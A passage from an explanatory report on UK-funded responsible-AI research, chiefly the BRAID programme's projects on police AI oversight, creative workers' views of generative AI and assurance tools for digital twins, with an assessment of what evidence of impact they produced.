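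If every project received the average award, the seven that aimed to check or measure AI got about £6.3 million between them. Some of the product developers will also have done useful safety work, because AI sold to the construction industry has to be reasonably reliable, but their main output was a product. Robok, whose winning project covered logistics "efficiency, transparency and safety", later got money from a separate £32 million round of 98 BridgeAI projects. UKRI's *AI projects backed by £32 million to turbocharge productivity* describes Robok's tool as one that monitors efficiency and finds bottlenecks in warehouses.

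Measuring any gain in safety would require figures from before and after the projects, such as how often Algomo's system gave false answers or how much Wyser's error rates differed between groups of speakers. UKRI did not say that it would collect or publish such figures. Most of the projects should have finished by the middle of 2025. No results from them have been found, though some companies may have published theirs without much publicity.

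## What did the BRAID responsible-AI projects study, and what did they find?

BRAID paid for ten short research projects on how schools, police forces, artists and others could use AI responsibly, and later for three much larger ones. The best-documented short projects found gaps in the oversight of police AI, widespread worry among creative workers about job security, and few ethical standards for digital twins, which are computer models of real systems. There is little sign so far that any organisation has changed its practice as a result.

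### Why a humanities council funds work on AI

Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor direct BRAID from the University of Edinburgh, in partnership with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC. AHRC launched the programme in 2022 and plans to spend £15.9 million on it. The end date has changed since the February 2024 announcement, and UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, updated in October 2026, gives it as May 2029.

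AHRC wants AI that the public can trust and businesses will adopt, and some obstacles to this are not technical. For example, a statistician can measure how often a model wrongly labels someone as likely to reoffend, but deciding how many such mistakes a police force may accept is a legal and ethical question. BRAID's directors want the public to discuss what a good future with AI would look like, as well as how to reduce harm. The best-documented projects were closer to social science than to history or literature, and relied on interviews, workshops and surveys.

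### The ten scoping projects

AHRC announced £2 million for the ten projects, but UKRI now gives the total as £2.2 million, or £220,000 each on average. Northumbria University's *Researching ethical review to support responsible AI in policing* (2024) valued its own project at £286,000 at full economic cost, of which a research council normally pays 80%. The teams were to start on 1 February 2024 and work for six months. UKRI described their aims at the outset:

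| Setting | Lead | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | University of Edinburgh | Find out from young people what generative AI could look like in secondary education |
| Policing | Northumbria University | Study how ethical review affects the AI that police use |
| Museums | University of Sheffield | Explore AI for visitors to the Royal Armouries, given biases that stem from the collections' colonial history |
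| Libraries | University of Glasgow | Develop a way to include the knowledge of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities when libraries build AI |
| Creative work | Queen Mary University of London | Assess how generative AI affects creative workers' rights and conditions |
| Creative work | Bournemouth University | Study collaboration between people and AI in making media, including copyright and job security |
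| Creative work | University of Nottingham | Examine the tension between creativity, authenticity and responsibility |
| City streets | University of Warwick | Compare the principles of responsible AI with what people meet in the street, such as automated vehicles and surveillance |
| Organisations adopting AI | University of Sheffield | Work out shared values and principles with four partner organisations |
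| Digital twins | Alan Turing Institute | Develop a tool that helps developers show that a system is trustworthy |

The Edinburgh team held workshops at three secondary schools in June 2024, using speculative exercises to help pupils think about AI in the classroom. *What's at Stake?* (Atabey, Botta and colleagues, 2026) turns the pupils' messages to teachers and decision-makers into a 36-page illustrated booklet. The team also published a short report on policy in Scottish schools. In *Imaginaries of responsible Generative AI in secondary education*, Ross, Priyadharshini and colleagues argue that too narrow a range of voices shapes ideas about AI in schools, and that debates about responsible AI tend to be abstract. Workshops at three schools can reveal concerns that adults had missed, but not how many pupils share them.

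### How an ethics committee influences police AI

A data ethics committee has advised West Midlands Police since 2019. Its members include academics, lay people and police representatives. The force's data scientists bring their plans, such as a model that forecasts reoffending, to the committee, which can advise them to proceed, make changes or stop. The Chief Constable does not have to take the advice.

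For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues interviewed 26 people: ten from the committee, six from the police and their data team, and ten community representatives. They also read the committee's minutes and tried to look at the tools. Of the six projects they selected, only two had a live dashboard, and one of those was confidential.

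They concluded that the committee influenced the force. Data scientists planned new projects with its likely objections in mind, and officers said they had learned about problems they had not considered. The extent of this influence was harder to establish, because it was unclear from the minutes how far the force had followed the advice. There was also no clear procedure for bringing a tool back to the committee once officers were using it. This is a serious gap, since a model that seems fair before it is used may do harm when officers act on its predictions.

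Some interviewees thought the committee focused too much on privacy and discrimination, and wanted it to consider other rights too, including the right to a fair trial and the state's duty to protect life. The duty to protect life could count for a police tool as well as against it. Community representatives were often unsure what the committee did, and worried that they knew too little about technology to contribute. Some police staff thought the committee occasionally strayed into operational decisions that belonged to the force.

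Oswald and colleagues recommended that the force and the committee keep records of what happened to each piece of advice, publish them where appropriate, and agree on when tools already in use should return for review. They also suggested an annual report and a bank of past cases.

Marion Oswald, who led the study, has chaired the committee since it began, and a second researcher was also a member. Colleagues with no direct link to the committee chose which committee and data team members to interview and analysed the interviews. But one of the two researchers on the committee helped to refine the study's themes, and one did much of the work on the final report, so the study's criticisms of the committee are more convincing than its praise.

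A few well-placed interviewees can establish that a review procedure is missing, but showing that ethics committees make police AI fairer would require comparing forces that have a committee with forces that don't, or the same force before and after it had one. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* (2024) called the research "a blueprint for a national model of oversight", which seems premature.

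### What creative workers said about generative AI

David Leslie led Queen Mary's project, CREAATIF, with partners including the Institute for the Future of Work and four unions. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) reports on three workshops with 52 freelancers, held in April and May 2024, and 283 responses to two online surveys, collected between June and October. It also draws on interviews with employers who hire freelancers and law firms that represent those employers.

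In the surveys, 68% of respondents said that generative AI had reduced their job security, and 31% said it had improved their productivity. The same person can experience both, since a translator may work faster by correcting a machine's draft but earn less because clients pay less for corrections. One translator reported being "no longer commissioned to produce work, but to review AI-generated content".

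AI's effects varied a good deal. Job security had fallen for 86% of respondents in translation and 82% in the performing arts. Women were twice as likely as men to say they had less choice over how, when and where they worked (32% against 16%). But 67% of respondents said AI had made no difference to the support they felt from others at work.

These percentages are poor estimates for the whole industry. The researchers distributed the first survey mainly through the partner unions, and three-quarters of all respondents were union members. People who had lost work to AI may also have been more likely to answer. Some groups were small, with only 38 respondents working in translation. The surveys recorded what people believed AI had done to their work, without checking their earnings or contracts. The results are still decent evidence that some workers had already lost out by 2024, and that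 translators were among the worst affected.

CREAATIF's *Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures* describes the 335 participants as freelancers, although 64 of the survey respondents did not say they were freelance or self-employed. It makes seven main recommendations, including payments to people whose work trains AI, more openness about training data, and labels for human-made work. The surveys help show why workers might want these policies, but not whether the policies would work. For instance, a "human made" label would raise artists' incomes only if customers would pay more for labelled work.

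### A tool for showing that digital twins are trustworthy

Researchers use digital twins to model both the human heart and the natural environment. Christopher Burr's team at the Turing worked on an open-source platform for building assurance cases, like the mock case in the nuclear sandbox. According to Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins*, developers can use the platform to link each claim about a twin to its evidence.

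The team wanted to use this method to put into practice the Gemini Principles, nine British guidelines for digital twins with headings such as quality, security and public good. The researchers surveyed 50 people who worked on digital twins, 33 of them in the UK, and recruited them through newsletters and social media.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results* reports that 72% of respondents worked for organisations with no established definition or framework for a trustworthy and ethical digital twin. Most organisations (68%) checked their own twins, usually with staff who did not specialise in such work. They mostly checked technical and economic performance, with less attention to safety and even less to ethics and law. Respondents generally thought the principles were relevant, but many found them only moderately valuable in practice. One objected that public good was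 hard to measure objectively.

When asked about a tool for building assurance cases, 48% of respondents (24 people) said it would increase trust in their digital twins, 38% were interested but wanted to know more, and 14% saw no value in it. This response is encouraging for a new tool but is little evidence of how well the tool works. Most respondents also wanted a demonstration of its value before they would spend time on an assurance case.

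*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins*, by Burr, Anderson and colleagues, describes workshops in which people from several sectors helped to design assurance cases. Participants prioritised explainability in healthcare, accuracy in environmental modelling and safety in infrastructure, which suggests that a single checklist would suit none of these sectors well. But a well-organised assurance case can still rest on bad evidence. A better test of the platform would be whether independent reviewers catch more faults when developers use it.

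### What the £7.6 million second phase paid for

AHRC had hoped the scoping projects would lead to larger "demonstrators" that would try out responsible AI in real settings. UKRI (2023) told applicants that the scoping teams might help develop them. The timetable made this difficult, because any scoping team that bid for a demonstrator had to do so before it had most of its results. *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators*, a draft bid by the Turing team, gives the deadline for full bids as 27 June 2024, about a month before the scoping projects were due to end. The schools team ran its workshops in June, and CREAATIF's first survey had been open for only two weeks by the deadline.

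UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* names the three winners, which share £3.5 million:

- Royal Holloway is developing AI tools to help musicians find audiences, keep track of where material comes from and get a fair reward.
- The University of Nottingham is studying how artists, museums and archives could use AI to create, record, preserve and restage artworks.
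- Bath Spa University is producing toolkits for governing AI's effects on the environment.

Only the Nottingham project has an obvious link to a scoping project. Its leader, Lydia Farina, also led Nottingham's scoping work on creative AI, so the project probably grew out of that work, though UKRI does not say so. Coventry University's *Responsible use of AI in the creation, archiving, reactivation and conservation* lists its value as £1,098,711 and its end date as January 2028. Some of its researchers are working with disabled dancers because technologies such as motion capture are often designed for a standard body, according to Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects*.

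According to the University of Edinburgh's *Towards embedding responsible AI in the school system*, its schools team had also meant to prepare for a demonstrator, but none of the three demonstrators is about education. If the Turing team submitted its draft, it did not win one either.

BRAID has awarded 25 fellowships, which place researchers with organisations such as Microsoft, the BBC and Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. AHRC announced the first 17 in May 2024, at a cost of £2.4 million. Some or all of that money may have come from BRAID's first phase, since the plan for the second phase was to fund "further rounds". The plan for the skills strand included an online course to teach people what to ask before using an AI system for the first time (University of Edinburgh, 2025).

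Seven joint projects with American researchers began in 2025. According to UKRI's call for bids, the British side of each could receive up to £150,000, and the US National Endowment for the Humanities would fund the American side. No full breakdown of the second phase's £7.6 million has been found, but if it paid for the British side of these projects as well as the demonstrators, at least £3 million was left for fellowships, training and running costs.

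### Did anyone change their practice?

No clear case has turned up of a school, employer or regulator changing its practices because of a scoping project. The closest evidence for the police comes from Northumbria University's announcement, in which Matt Welsted, an assistant chief constable in the West Midlands, called the recommendations "invaluable" but did not say which of them the force would adopt. The announcement came nine days after the report, so the committee's later minutes would be better evidence.

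The CREAATIF team wrote a briefing for Parliament, and the head of the broadcasting and entertainment union Bectu endorsed the project's recommendations when they came out in June 2025 (Bectu, 2025). However, Bectu was a project partner, and employers and AI companies are the ones who would have to change their contracts.

The government used the Turing's platform as a case study, but this was probably not a result of the BRAID project. The University of York mentions the case study when describing the platform's earlier development, and calls the BRAID project "the next phase". DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit worked with the Turing team on the BRAID project, which gave the ministry a direct way to learn the results.

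The fellowships may be more likely to change practice than the scoping projects were, because each fellow works directly with an organisation that could use the research. The demonstrator projects have three years and are supposed to test something in a real setting. If their teams record how musicians or archives work before and after the trial, they could produce evidence that a six-month study could not.
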